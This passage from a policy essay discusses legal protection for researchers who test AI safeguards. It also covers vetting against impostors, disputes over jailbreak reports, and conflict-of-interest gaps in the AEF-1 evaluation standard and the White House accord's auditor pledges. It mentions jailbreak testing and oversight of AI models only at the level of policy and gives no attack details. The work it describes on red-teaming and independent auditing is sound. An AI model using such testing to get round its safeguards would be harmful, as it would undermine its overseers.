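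Neither proposal fully protects researchers. A company can promise not to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and some material is illegal to generate even for research. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidance and, where necessary, change the law.

### Attackers who pose as researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection depends on what people do, so someone who breaks the rules can't claim it by calling themselves a researcher. If criminals tried this, as companies may fear, the company could still sue them and the state could still prosecute.

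A company gives up very little by promising not to sue careful researchers, because the threat of a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter a fraudster using a stolen identity.

Letting a court judge good faith afterwards works less well for account closures. The court may rule months later, and by then an impostor may have obtained a working attack that closing the account quickly might have prevented. Models have also become much better at hacking since 2024, so trusting the wrong person can do more damage.

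Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. Each organisation would have its own access keys so that the company could trace misuse. This would stop many impostors, but it would also exclude people like Southen who have no institution to approve them. The paper proposes an appeal process for them. The company could still suspend an account automatically, as long as it explained why and someone outside the enforcement team reviewed the case within a few days. Most impostors would not want to appeal, because they would have to say who they were and what they were testing.

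Researchers can also reduce the risk. They can often show that a safeguard fails by asking for something harmless that the company forbids, rather than for instructions for a weapon. The risk of impostors therefore justifies vetting people before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't justify a general ban on testing.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw

A researcher with full legal protection still depends on the company to take the report seriously. Companies decide which problems their programmes cover, and many exclude jailbreaks. A company that pays only for reports it accepts saves money by rejecting them, and it may make payment conditional on silence. An independent reviewer could settle disputes about payment. Researchers should still be free to publish a rejected report after giving reasonable notice, since a company that says a finding is not a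 flaw can hardly argue that it is too dangerous to describe.

Evaluators invited to examine a company's private systems usually have to sign confidentiality agreements. Some secrecy is reasonable, since they may see customers' data or details that would help someone steal the model. But Transluce acknowledges that such agreements may prevent it from following its own disclosure policy, though it promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as it can. The public therefore can't tell from the policy what Transluce would disclose about a particular model.

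The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes limits on what AI companies can keep secret. Evaluators would control what they write and could speak directly to the company's board. The company could remove material from a public report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It could not retaliate over unflattering conclusions or make payment depend on the findings.

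Intellectual property is the weakest of these limits, because a company might claim that its safeguards' failure rate is a trade secret. An evaluator should at least be able to say that the company removed something and why.

AI companies now also report flaws in other people's systems, which makes their own secrecy harder to defend. Outsiders may need to allow more time for a flaw in a model than Anthropic allows for a software bug. But a company that sets deadlines for volunteers to fix flaws cannot reasonably demand indefinite silence about its own products. AI companies also have a commercial interest in how rivals' flaws become public, so they could reduce suspicion by publishing one set of rules for the reports they send and receive, and explaining any differences.

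### Independence under AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, the company that makes a system may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and have a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also complete a checklist showing readers which conditions they met.

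Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left, worked there as consultants or have a job offer. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out one assessment of Anthropic, a member of the team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

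Another gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a company's rival from controlling its evaluator, though it does stop the company itself from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, would assess OpenAI from inside the company. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on with the assessment. Under US heart specialists' stricter rules for writing medical guidelines, someone with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

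None of this shows that METR or Goodfire reached a wrong conclusion. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure, which told readers more than the checklist question required. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier post by Bak-Coleman, also criticises evaluators for sharing donors and staff with the AI industry. Some overlap is hard to avoid while few people outside the companies understand these systems, but the forum could close the clearest gaps by asking about the past few years and about job offers, and by excluding people with a direct stake from decisions about the findings.

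Conflicts of interest can exist without payment. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to write a lenient report, and disclosure alone won't remove that incentive. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for the most favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. They also call for new ways to pay auditors that depend less on the company being audited.

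AEF-1 makes these problems easier to see, because outsiders can compare an evaluator's answers with what they know. But the standard is voluntary, so it gives evaluators no right of access if a company refuses, and breaking it carries no legal penalty unless a contract or regulator requires compliance.

### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and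 said that AI companies should police themselves.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

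Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound. A company could say it had kept the promise whether it hired experts and gave them wide access to its records or hired the firm that designed its controls to check a few of them.

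The administration can embarrass a company that misses a deadline, but the accord gives it no power to fine the company or demand the auditor's report. Auditors report to the board committee, so users may never learn the findings. A company that lied to customers about passing an audit might face action under ordinary consumer law, but that would not improve the audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditing. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving people from outside the AI and auditing industries substantial representation on the new body's board, which would help keep auditors and AI companies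 from writing lenient rules for themselves.

Even a strict auditing system would not replace uninvited researchers. An auditor usually examines the risks named in a contract, while an outsider can investigate problems that neither the company nor the auditor thought to include. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore asks companies to admit evaluators and also to give independent researchers broader access.
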